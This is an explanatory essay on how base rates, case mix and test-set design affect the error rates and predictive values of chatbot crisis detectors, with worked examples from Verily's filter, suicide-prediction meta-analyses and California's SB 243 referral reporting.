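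In counts, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted. All 10 have fresh marks, and so do 190 of the other 99,990, so 10 of the 200 people with marks, or 5%, are addicted. This is much easier to see with counts, which already include the base rate, so it needs no separate step.

A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which Weber and colleagues cite, found that on average 4% of participants solved such problems when given percentages, and still only 24% when given counts. Weber and colleagues asked participants to write down their working and found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities, which lost the advantage of using counts. They suspect this is partly because German mathematics lessons teach students to solve such problems with probabilities.

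Researchers disagree about why counts help. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) describes nearly two decades of debate, but also a general consensus that showing how the groups are nested helps. For a crisis detector, this means showing that 495 of the 8,491 flags are real crises. "Expect about 8,500 flags per million messages, of which about 500 will be real" is probably harder to misread than a sensitivity, a specificity and a prevalence. Writing such a statement requires an estimate of the prevalence, which the experiments gave to participants.

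### What if the conversation is already about despair?

The 6% chance that a flagged conversation involves a crisis is an average over all flags, including those on murder mysteries and song lyrics. A company needs that average to decide how many reviewers to hire. But a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation and finds an hour of talk about hopelessness has reason to doubt that the 6% applies to it. For a particular conversation, the better prior is the prevalence of crises among conversations like it.

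The prevalence of a condition can greatly change how likely a positive result is to be correct. Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, applies one test, with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90%, in two clinics. A positive result means an 8% chance of disease in the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% do. Smaller differences in prevalence also matter. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* puts the rate of depression in the United States at 4.8% for men and 8.5% for women. If a test finds 70% of depressed people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, a positive result is correct for about 41% of the men it flags and 57% of the women. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* calculates that an algorithm predicting these outcomes with a likelihood ratio of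 10 would have a predictive value from 0.1% to 66%, depending on the population.

We can split the million messages in the same way. In this invented example, 20,000 of them come from conversations already about despair, and these contain 400 of the 500 crises. The prevalence is therefore 2% in this group and about 0.01% elsewhere. If the filter's error rates are the same in both groups, the results are as follows.

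| Messages from | Messages | Crises | Crises flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about despair | 20,000 | 400 | 396 | 157 | 71.6% |
| Other conversations | 980,000 | 100 | 99 | 7,839 | 1.2% |
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 500 | 495 | 7,996 | 5.8% |

On these numbers, the reviewer is right to take the flag seriously, since nearly three quarters of the flags in despairing conversations are real. Knowing the subject of the conversation lets the reviewer separate a small group of flags that are mostly real from a large group that are almost all false, but the total number of false alarms stays the same.

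But the filter's error rates are probably not the same in both groups. People who are grieving or have just been left by a partner use many of the same words as people who are suicidal, so more of the harmless messages in these conversations will look like crises. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of these harmless messages instead of 0.8%, it raises 1,960 false alarms in this group and the predictive value falls from 71.6% to 17%. In the most extreme case, where all 7,996 false alarms come from conversations about despair, a flag in this group would be right only 4.7% of the time. That is less often than the average flag, even though crises are forty times as common in this group as in all traffic.

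A reviewer who starts from a higher prior because of the despair, then applies the likelihood ratio of 124, could count the same evidence twice, since the despair may also be why the filter flagged the message. That ratio describes how well the filter tells crises from harmless messages in its test set. Once the reviewer knows the conversation is about despair, the relevant ratio is how much more often the filter flags suicidal despair than other despair, and this could be far lower.

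To use the prevalence in a subgroup, an analyst needs the detector's sensitivity and specificity in that subgroup and a rule for which conversations belong to it. The same rule must apply when measuring the rates and when using them. Otherwise a reviewer could decide after seeing each flag whether the conversation was "about despair", and would tend to include the ones that looked like crises.

Prevalence is harder to estimate in a narrow group because there are fewer cases to count. If clinicians read 200 randomly chosen messages from despairing conversations and find 4 crises, their estimate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Across that range, the predictive value could be anywhere from about 41% to 87%, even if the filter's error rates are known exactly. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Levi (1996) argued that the precision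 of a base rate interacts with what is known about the reference class, the group the rate describes. He also allowed that there may be no single correct probability for a case. The rate for despairing conversations describes this conversation much better than the overall rate does, but it is less certain because it is based on far less data.

A second detector can remove many of the false alarms because crises are much more common among flagged messages. The 8,491 flagged messages have a prevalence of 5.8%, over a hundred times that of the original million. If a second detector were run only on these, and flagged 95% of the crises and 5% of the harmless messages, it would keep about 470 crises and 400 false alarms. More than half of the remaining flags would be real, whereas the same error rates on the full million would produce about 50,000 false alarms. However, the harmless messages that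 the first detector flagged are the ones that look most like crises, so a second detector that works in a similar way will probably flag many more than 5% of them.

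## What does a false negative rate say about misses in ordinary traffic?

In the million-message example, Verily's filter misses 5 crises. These are 1% of the crises, 0.0005% of all messages, and about 0.0005% of the messages the filter doesn't flag. A company could call any of these percentages its "miss rate".

Only the first is the false negative rate. Only crises count in its denominator, so adding or removing harmless messages can't change it, however rare crises are. Those messages do change every figure whose denominator includes them. In the table below, the 500 crises and the 5 misses stay the same while the number of harmless messages grows.

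| | 1,000 messages | 50,000 messages | 1,000,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Missed crises | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misses as a share of crises (false negative rate) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Misses as a share of all messages | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| Misses as a share of unflagged messages (false omission rate) | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.0005% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.0% | 99.99% | 99.9995% |

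Misses as a share of all messages fall a thousandfold from left to right, although the filter hasn't caught a single extra crisis. The link between the two rates is a multiplication:

misses as a share of all messages = false negative rate × prevalence

Missed crises make up 1% × 0.05% = 0.0005% of the million messages. This share is tiny partly because the filter misses only one crisis in 100, but mostly because only one message in 2,000 is a crisis.

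### A detector that never flags anything

Suppose a company replaces the filter with a program that never flags anything. The program misses all 500 crises, but its accuracy is 99.95%, higher than the filter's 99.2%. The company could also truthfully report a negative predictive value of 99.95%, because 999,500 of the million unflagged messages contain no crisis.

Flagging messages by coin toss would also give a negative predictive value of 99.95%, since about 500,000 messages would go unflagged and some 250 of them would be crises. At this prevalence, a detector can score lower only if it flags harmless messages more readily than crises. Every detector that is better than chance therefore scores between 99.95% and 100%, which is 100% when rounded to a whole number.

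The Verily team's comparison shows how much this can hide. The team tested both OpenAI's moderation model and a general-purpose safety model from the chip company Nvidia on the same messages. Neither was built to cover every kind of crisis in the set. The "in traffic" rows below apply each model's test results to the million messages.

| | Verily's filter | OpenAI's moderation model | Nvidia's safety model | Never flags |
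|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 1% | 58% | 24% | 100% |
| Crises missed out of 500 | 5 | 290 | 120 | 500 |
| Negative predictive value, test set | 99.0% | 63.2% | 75.8% | 50% |
| Negative predictive value, in traffic | 99.9995% | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| Accuracy, test set | 99.1% | 70.9% | 75.7% | 50% |
| Accuracy, in traffic | 99.2% | 99.87% | 75.6% | 99.95% |
| F1, test set | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0 |
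| F1, in traffic | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0 |

OpenAI's model has a low negative predictive value on the test set, at 63.2%. In ordinary traffic the value is 99.97%, but the model still misses more than half of the crises.

Negative predictive value is useful for planning a search for misses that involves reading unflagged messages at random. For Verily's filter, about one unflagged message in 198,000 is a crisis. Negative predictive value does not measure how many crises the filter catches.

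Accuracy has a similar problem, because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common crises and non-crises are:

accuracy = sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity and specificity count equally toward accuracy on a test set that is half positive and half negative. In real traffic, specificity has 99.95% of the weight, so accuracy is almost equal to specificity and misses barely affect it. This is why the accuracy of OpenAI's model rises from 70.9% on the test set to 99.87% in traffic. The accuracy of Verily's filter barely changes because its sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal.

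### Why F1 falls so far

F1 is a score that machine-learning researchers often use when the thing they are looking for is rare. It combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. In counts, the formula is:

F1 = 2 × caught crises / (2 × caught crises + false alarms + misses)

The formula leaves out harmless messages that the detector correctly ignores, so a program that never flags anything scores 0 however rare crises are.

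On its test set, Verily's filter has an F1 of 1,782 / (1,782 + 7 + 9), or 0.99. (The F1 of 0.939 in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* is an average over kinds of crisis.) For the million messages, its F1 is 990 / (990 + 7,996 + 5), or 0.11. The filter catches 99% of crises in both cases, so the whole fall comes from false alarms, which the two scores alone don't show.

Like positive predictive value, F1 can favour a detector that flags very little. In ordinary traffic, OpenAI's moderation model has an F1 more than twice that of Verily's filter. That ranking is also uncertain, because it depends on the model's single false alarm in 900 harmless test messages. The 95% confidence interval for the model's specificity extends down to 99.4%, and at that specificity its F1 would be about 0.06.

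### From rates to people

Small percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, a detector with a false negative rate of 1% would miss 12,000 of them each week, and one with a rate of 10% would miss 120,000.

For Verily's filter, 1% is probably the wrong rate to use here, because it covers every kind of crisis in the test set. The team also published the filter's errors for each kind of crisis, both for the full set and for the flagged messages alone. Subtracting one from the other shows that 5 of the 9 misses were about eating disorders, 3 about suicide and 1 about neglect. Roughly 125 of the test messages involved suicide, so the filter missed about 2.4% of those. At that rate, it would miss around 29,000 of 1.2 million people a week.

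The estimate is very rough. With 3 misses in 125, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 7%, or 6,000 to more than 80,000 people. The estimate also applies a miss rate for single messages to people, who may send several.

Multiplying a test's false negative rate by a number of users assumes that the rate is the same for those users. Verily's test messages were all simulated, and 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. If real users are less direct, the filter could miss many more of them.

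### Two opposite misreadings

A false negative rate is the share of crises that a detector misses, so the number of misses in ordinary traffic also depends on how common crises are. If 0.05% of messages are crises, a 10% false negative rate means one missed crisis per 20,000 messages. A headline based on a benchmark made up entirely of crises might say that a chatbot's detector "fails 10% of the time", which readers could easily take to mean 10% of conversations. Ten percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 80 million people, while 10% of the 1.2 million who show signs of suicidal planning is 120,000.

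A benchmark's failure rate may also have a different denominator, such as all the test prompts, including harmless ones. A reader needs to check the denominator before using the rate to estimate missed crises. OpenAI's moderation model got 29% of Verily's messages wrong, but 523 of its 524 errors were missed crises, and it missed 58% of the crises. Reading the 29% as a false negative rate would underestimate the model's misses by half.

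Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take a very small rate from real use for the false negative rate. Suppose a company reports that its detector missed a crisis in one of every 10,000 conversations. To get the false negative rate, we have to divide that figure by the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Crises per 10,000 conversations | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
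| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The company's figure is true in all four rows, even though the detector is very good in the first and has caught nothing in the last.

Comparing services by misses per conversation is unfair to services that attract people in distress. If 1% of conversations on a mental-health app are crises, a detector with a false negative rate of 1% misses 100 crises per million conversations. On a general chatbot where 0.05% are crises, the same detector misses 5, so the app would look twenty times worse. In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues specify which miss rates they bound and say they don't estimate the rate of missed risk among all conversations.

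### California's count of referrals

Some published figures will have no denominator. California's SB 243, which became law in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It requires operators to have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

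As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) also requires operators to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, beginning July 1, 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referral notifications the operator issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. It must also describe the operator's protocols for handling users' suicidal thoughts and for restricting what the chatbot says about suicide, and it may include nothing else. The office will post the data online.

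The California Department of Public Health says in *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) that the information will help it "better understand the scope and nuances of suicide-related issues" on these platforms. The protocols may help with that, but referral counts can't show how common crises are or how many the operator misses. Here are three invented services that each handle a million messages and send one referral for every flag.

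| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals reported | 8,491 | 8,491 | 8,491 |
| Crisis messages | 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Crises that led to a referral | 495 | 50 | 8,491 |
| Referrals without a crisis | 7,996 | 8,441 | 0 |
| Missed crises | 5 | 450 | 1,509 |
| False negative rate | 1% | 90% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0% |

All three would report the same number. A referral count adds correct referrals to false alarms and leaves out misses, so it gives neither error rate. To calculate the false negative rate, the office would need to know how many referrals were for real crises and how many crises got no referral. For the false positive rate, it would need the number of false alarms and the number of non-crises.

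The report won't include the number of messages, conversations or users either. Even if it did, dividing referrals by messages would give only the flag rate, which is 0.849% for all three services. The report also counts notifications rather than people, so someone who receives twenty is counted twenty times.

A larger referral count isn't necessarily better or worse. On the same million messages, Verily's filter would produce 8,491 referrals and OpenAI's moderation model about 1,200. If two operators published these figures, the second might appear to have far fewer users in trouble when it had actually missed more of them. An operator could also increase its count by showing the hotline number to everyone. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the legal newspaper Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so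 operators may count different things.

An analysis by the California Legislature describes a version of the bill with broader reporting requirements. Operators would have reported how many times they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how many times the chatbot brought up suicide, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. The count of detections would still have mixed real crises with false alarms and left out misses. Together with a count of referrals, though, it could have shown how often an operator detected a possible crisis and sent no referral.

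Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on January 1, 2027 also require operators to publish a yearly number of referrals (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Washington's law counts eating disorders as self-harm, so an operator that follows each state's wording could report more referrals there, even with the same detector and similar users.

California passed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It leaves the annual report unchanged but adds duties to protect children (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, an operator that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version, and the assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations. Independent audits come later, and their reports must document how the operator tested its safeguards.

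These documents could contain a detector's false negative rate on a benchmark, but the law doesn't require one, and operators don't have to publish the full assessment. Even a regulator who had both the benchmark rate and the referral count couldn't work out how many crises the operator had missed. The regulator would also need the number of real crises among the operator's users, which neither law requires operators to report, and evidence that the detector performs as well on those users as it did on the benchmark.

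## Do sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the test set?

The calculations for a million messages used the error rates from Verily's test set, on the assumption that they would hold in ordinary traffic. Textbooks support this assumption with the rule that sensitivity and specificity don't depend on prevalence. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable measures of test performance" and mentions only in brackets that study design and population can make them vary in practice.

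Sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes only if the mix of cases also stays the same. If a tester doubles the number of crises by copying each one, the detector still catches the same share. But ordinary traffic contains different crises from the test set, and they may be harder or easier to recognise.

### Sensitivity is an average over kinds of crisis

A detector usually has a different sensitivity for each kind of crisis. Its overall sensitivity is the average of these, weighted by how common each kind is:

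overall sensitivity = (share of kind 1 × sensitivity for kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × sensitivity for kind 2) + …

The shares are shares of all crises, so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of explicit crises, such as "I'm going to kill myself tonight", and 60% of indirect ones, such as "they'll all be better off soon". If 91% of crises are explicit, as in Verily's test set, the detector's overall sensitivity is 0.91 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.60 = 0.955, so it misses 4.5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 crises with this mix and two others.

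| Explicit share of crises | Explicit crises missed | Indirect crises missed | Sensitivity | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 9 | 36 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 4 | 240 | 75.6% | 24% |
| 10% (a deliberately hard set) | 1 | 360 | 63.9% | 36% |

Every row uses the same detector. If 40% of the crises in real traffic are explicit, the miss rate on the first test set is less than a fifth of the true rate, and the miss rate on the hard set is one and a half times the true rate. The hard set is closer here, but it would be the more misleading of the two for a service where nearly everyone in crisis says so explicitly.

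In the first row, indirect crises are 9% of the total but account for 80% of the misses. A reader who sees only the overall miss rate of 4.5% cannot know this. With the two separate sensitivities, the reader could calculate the miss rate for any mix and would know that it lies between 1% and 40%.

The mix of explicit and indirect crises can also change which of two detectors catches more. Suppose a second detector catches 95% of explicit crises and 80% of indirect ones. On the test set, where 91% of crises are explicit, it catches 93.7% overall, compared with 95.5% for the first detector. If only 40% are explicit, it catches 86% and the first catches 75.6%. The first detector catches more only when over 83% of crises are explicit, so a company that chose between them using this test set could pick the one that misses more crises in real conversations.

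### Specificity depends on the harmless messages

Specificity is likewise an average over kinds of harmless message. Suppose the first detector wrongly flags 0.1% of easy messages, such as requests for recipes, and 20% of confusable ones, such as song lyrics about death. The table shows the results for three mixes of easy and confusable messages. Each mix assumes a million messages in total, 500 of them crises, and a sensitivity of 75.6%.

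| Confusable share of harmless messages | Specificity | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | about 1,000 | 27% |
| 1% | 99.7% | about 2,990 | 11% |
| 50% | 89.95% | about 100,450 | 0.4% |

If 1% of the harmless messages in traffic are confusable, a tester whose harmless test messages were all recipes would expect a third of the false alarms that actually occur, while one who made half of them confusable would expect 34 times the actual number.

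A test set's crisis messages can be easier to classify than those in real conversations, while its harmless messages are harder. For example, a test set that combines blunt statements of intent with song lyrics about death will probably overstate the detector's sensitivity and understate its specificity.

Doctors have seen the same thing with a blood test for heart failure. In a study of emergency patients with shortness of breath, the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 76% across all patients. Doctors were unsure of the diagnosis for about a quarter of them, the group for whom a test is most needed. In that group, sensitivity was nearly the same at 88%, but specificity was only 55%.

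### Why prevalence and case mix change together

Testers can't deal with case mix and prevalence separately, because the two tend to change together. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are a matter of degree, and doctors set a cutoff for diagnosis, such as a certain level of blood sugar. Every measurement has some error, which matters most for people close to the cutoff, because a small error can put them on the wrong side of it.

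In one simulated population, a trait followed a single bell curve, and everyone above a fixed value had the disease. When the whole curve moved down, fewer people had the disease, and a larger share of those who did were just above that value. The test's sensitivity fell, its specificity rose, and its likelihood ratios changed by as much as tenfold.

In a second simulation, the trait's distribution had two humps, one for healthy people and one for sick people, with few people in between. This can happen when researchers recruit patients from a hospital and healthy people from the community. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% for the single bell curve.

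Suicidal thinking is also a matter of degree, from a passing wish not to wake up to a plan with a date. If its severity follows something like the single curve, borderline cases will make up a larger share of the crises on a general chatbot, where crises are rare, than on a crisis line. A detector would then have lower sensitivity and higher specificity on the chatbot. But this is a guess about people's behaviour, and it could be wrong if many people mention suicide to a general chatbot only when they are desperate.

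Correcting a test result for prevalence therefore solves only part of the problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the invented example of a doctor choosing a test for bacterial infections. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. The doctor knows that only about 10% of patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection, applies Bayes' theorem correctly, and concludes that a positive result is right 78% of the time. In a second study, in the general population, the sensitivity is 72% and the specificity is 92%. With those figures, a positive result is right only half the time.

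The 5.8% predictive value for Verily's filter rests on the same kind of correction.

### What studies of medical tests found

According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, Ransohoff and Feinstein first described this problem in 1978, when they observed that a study can misrepresent a test's performance in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Later writers called this "spectrum bias". Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", because a test really does perform differently in different groups. They cite an exercise test for heart disease whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure, so a single figure for everyone would describe neither group well.

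Much of the later research concerns case-control studies, in which researchers select people with the disease separately from people without it. A tester who collects crisis messages from one source and harmless messages from another does much the same. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies often include people whose condition is more clear-cut than is usual in a clinic.

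Lijmer and colleagues (1999) measured how much this matters. They took 184 studies, which had evaluated 218 tests, and compared studies of the same test that had different designs. Their measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)) × (specificity / (1 − specificity))

Lijmer and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling that gives 48, the ratio for a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both about 87%.

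For a detector with a tested sensitivity of 99%, an overestimate of this size could mean that the true sensitivity is about 97%, if all of the error is in the sensitivity. The detector would then miss nearly three times as many crises as the test suggested.

Later work makes the threefold figure look less certain. A follow-up of 487 studies from a different set of meta-analyses found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high when researchers compared severe cases with healthy people. Only five studies had that design, so the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The overestimate was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Another analysis, of 705 studies, found that case-control designs had no statistically significant effect on average, but that the effect varied widely from test to test. Choosing clear-cut cases can inflate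 the results, but there is no standard correction for it.

Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined whether accuracy varies with prevalence, using 416 studies from 23 meta-analyses, each about one test. They excluded case-control studies. Within a meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity differed by 0 to 40 percentage points between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence. The association between prevalence and accuracy was statistically significant in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

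CT scans for blood clots in the lungs showed one of the largest changes. Their estimated sensitivity was 69% where 25% of patients had a clot and 98% where 82% did. Their estimated specificity was 97% at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one.

Leeflang and colleagues suspect that a third factor, such as the kind of patient a clinic sees, affects both prevalence and accuracy. They don't claim that prevalence itself causes these changes.

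A much larger analysis, of 6,909 studies, later found that sensitivity also varied with prevalence. Within each meta-analysis, the researchers compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. The odds of detecting a real case were 1.47 times as high in the high-prevalence studies, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the low-prevalence studies would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the high-prevalence ones.

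*Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter in reply, objects that the 6,909 results come from different tests for different conditions. It also argues that a test needs very high specificity where a disease is rare. If doctors choose their tests accordingly, the pattern could appear without any single test's performance changing. This is a fair warning about comparing tests for different diseases, but it applies less to the main result, because the researchers ranked studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis and so mostly compared similar studies. The letter also accepts that case mix can matter, giving the example of a home pregnancy test, which becomes more sensitive as the days since conception pass.

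If crisis detectors follow the same pattern, moving from an enriched test set to ordinary traffic should lower their sensitivity and raise their specificity. Even a small rise in specificity would remove many false alarms. But the median prevalence in Leeflang and colleagues' studies was 37%, and a trend among hospital patients may not hold for crises that appear in one message in 2,000.

### Suicide prediction: 82% or 46%?

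The nearest evidence on suicide comes from algorithms that predict later behaviour. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* reviews 53 studies, which cover 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. Seventeen used a case-control design. The other 36 were cohort studies, which take a whole group, such as all the patients of a hospital system, and look at what happened to them. The reviewers pooled the results separately for each design.

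| Outcome and design | Results pooled | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 82% (66–92%) | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 46% (35–58%) | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 45% (35–55%) | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 46% (29–63%) | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

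For self-harm, the algorithms missed 18% of cases in the case-control studies and 54% in the cohort studies. The reviewers found too few case-control studies of suicide alone to pool.

The predictive values for self-harm are almost the same in both designs because the reviewers calculated both using the cohort studies' prevalence of 2.1%, and the likelihood ratios are nearly equal. The case-control algorithms catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, in roughly the same proportion. They miss 18% of cases and the cohort algorithms miss 54%, but someone who checked only the share of flags that were correct would not see this difference.

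On the pooled figures, however, the diagnostic odds ratio is 2.8 times as high for the case-control studies (about 46) as for the cohorts (about 16). That is close to Lijmer and colleagues' 3.0, though the match may be a coincidence.

The review attributes the overestimate in case-control studies to artificial prevalence, since researchers often choose samples in which half the people are cases. This explains some high predictive values. In one of the studies, by Obeid and colleagues (2020), 51% of the 342 patients had harmed themselves and 86% of the algorithm's flags were correct. At a prevalence of 2.1%, with the same likelihood ratio, only about 12% would be correct. But artificial prevalence can't explain the gap in sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only from the cases. That gap must come from differences in the people studied, the data, the thresholds or the algorithms.

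The threshold probably explains part of the difference. When a study reported several thresholds, the reviewers took the 95th percentile, which flags only the 5% of people with the highest scores. Many of the cohort studies have a specificity of almost exactly 95%, which suggests that they used such a threshold. A strict threshold lowers sensitivity. But it can't explain all of the difference, because the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also differed. This is the chance that an algorithm scores a random case higher than a random non-case, and it was 0.93 in the case-control studies of self-harm and 0.80 in the cohorts.

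The two groups of studies also differed in whom they studied and what they tried to identify. One case-control study compared the blood counts of emergency patients who had attempted suicide with those of healthy people, 218 people in all, while one cohort study used the health records of 1.9 million hospital patients. Some of the case-control studies seem to have identified suicidal behaviour that was already in patients' notes, which should be easier than predicting it. The drop from 82% to 46% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the case-control design.

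The evidence is also of poor quality. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as high in 26 of the 53 studies, unclear in 24 and low in 3. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients to treat first, and are no better than older risk questionnaires.

Their estimates for other populations show that even with a likelihood ratio of 10, most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare. If an algorithm predicts suicide over a year in the general population, where the rate is 0.01%, 0.1% of its flags are correct. For suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, where the rate is 2%, 17% of its flags are correct. For repeated self-harm in the same patients, where the rate is 16%, 66% are correct.

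Sensitivity can be high in studies with other designs too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, pooled results from 42 studies of young people, only 4 of them case-control studies. The pooled sensitivity for suicide attempts was 80%. But only 5 of the studies tested a model on data from somewhere else. Most used cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. This prevents a model from scoring well just by memorising its training examples, but it can't measure how well the model performs on a new case mix, because both parts come from the same group of people.

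A crisis detector could also show high sensitivity in testing because the testers chose cases that were unusually easy to tell from the non-cases. But none of these sensitivities predicts a detector's own, because a detector reads a person's present words and doesn't have to predict later behaviour.

### What a study should report

Medical researchers have standard checklists for this problem. Under STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should describe how severe the disease was in people who had it and which other conditions the rest had. They should also estimate how accuracy varied between subgroups, centres or the people reading the results, as Usher-Smith and colleagues note. STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems, adds items on how researchers collected and used their datasets and on algorithmic bias.

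Reviewers of such studies use QUADAS-2 to check whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample of patients and avoided a case-control design and inappropriate exclusions. They also judge whether the patients match those the review is about. The reviewers of the suicide algorithms used this tool and rated 24 of the 53 studies as having a high risk of bias in patient selection.

An enriched set of crisis prompts would fail the first two questions almost by definition, since its makers choose the crises and the non-crises separately. The set can still be useful, but the description that STARD recommends becomes more important. For a crisis detector, this would mean stating how many of the crises were explicit and how many indirect, what the harmless messages were about, and how often the detector was wrong on each kind. Anyone who knew the mix of messages on a particular service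 could then put these error rates into the weighted-average formula.

The estimate might still be rough, because a test set can contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 9% of 900 test crises are indirect, the set has only 81 of them. A detector that catches 49 of those has a sensitivity of about 60% for indirect crises, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. On a service where 60% of crises are indirect, its overall miss rate could be from about 18% to 30%.

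The formula also assumes that the detector identifies indirect crises equally well in the test set and in traffic. "Indirect" covers messages from a thinly veiled goodbye to a question about life insurance, so the mix of cases can change within a category as well as between categories. Finer categories would help, but each would contain fewer messages.

The mix in real traffic is even harder to find out. If a company looked only at the crises its detector had flagged, it would overestimate the share that are explicit, because the detector catches those more often. In the invented example where 40% of crises are explicit, 52% of the flagged crises are explicit. A company that used 52% in the formula would estimate that its detector misses 20% of crises, when it actually misses 24%.

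## What do published crisis test sets contain, and which way do they push the figures?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows the mix of crises in real conversations, but the makers of a test set usually describe its contents. Readers can often use that description to guess whether the set makes errors look rarer or more common than they will be in use.

### Blunt crises and billing questions

Verily's test set contains 900 simulated crisis messages, 91% of them explicit, and 900 harmless messages about topics such as appointments and billing. It is not very hard for a filter to tell the two kinds apart, since a question about a refund has few words in common with a statement that someone wants to die.

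The Verily team also ran the filter on a second set, 794 messages about mental health from a content-safety dataset that Nvidia publishes. Clinicians labelled both sets. Sensitivity barely changed, from 99.0% to 98.2%, but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. The team's accuracy figure of 92.1% implies that about half of the 794 messages were crises, so the filter must have raised roughly 56 false alarms on 394 non-crisis messages, compared with 7 on 900 in Verily's own set.

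Here are both sets of error rates applied to a million messages, 500 of them crises.

| | Rates from Verily's own set | Rates from the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 495 | 491 |
| False alarms | 7,996 | 140,930 |
| Positive predictive value | 5.8% | 0.35% |

With the second set's rates, one alarm in 288 is real, compared with one in 17.

Neither column is a forecast for a general chatbot. The harmless messages in the second set are all about mental health, while most of a chatbot's are about code, recipes or homework. If 2% of the chatbot's harmless messages resembled the second set and the rest resembled Verily's own, the weighted-average formula would give a false positive rate of about 1.07% and a predictive value of 4.4%. The second set is probably the better guide to specificity for a mental-health app, where most conversations are about personal troubles. If 1% of the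 app's messages were crises, the predictive value would be about 6.6%.

The filter's miss rate will probably be higher in use than in the test, because real users are unlikely to be explicit 91% of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports the same weakness in chatbots. In a suicide benchmark from the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays, the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

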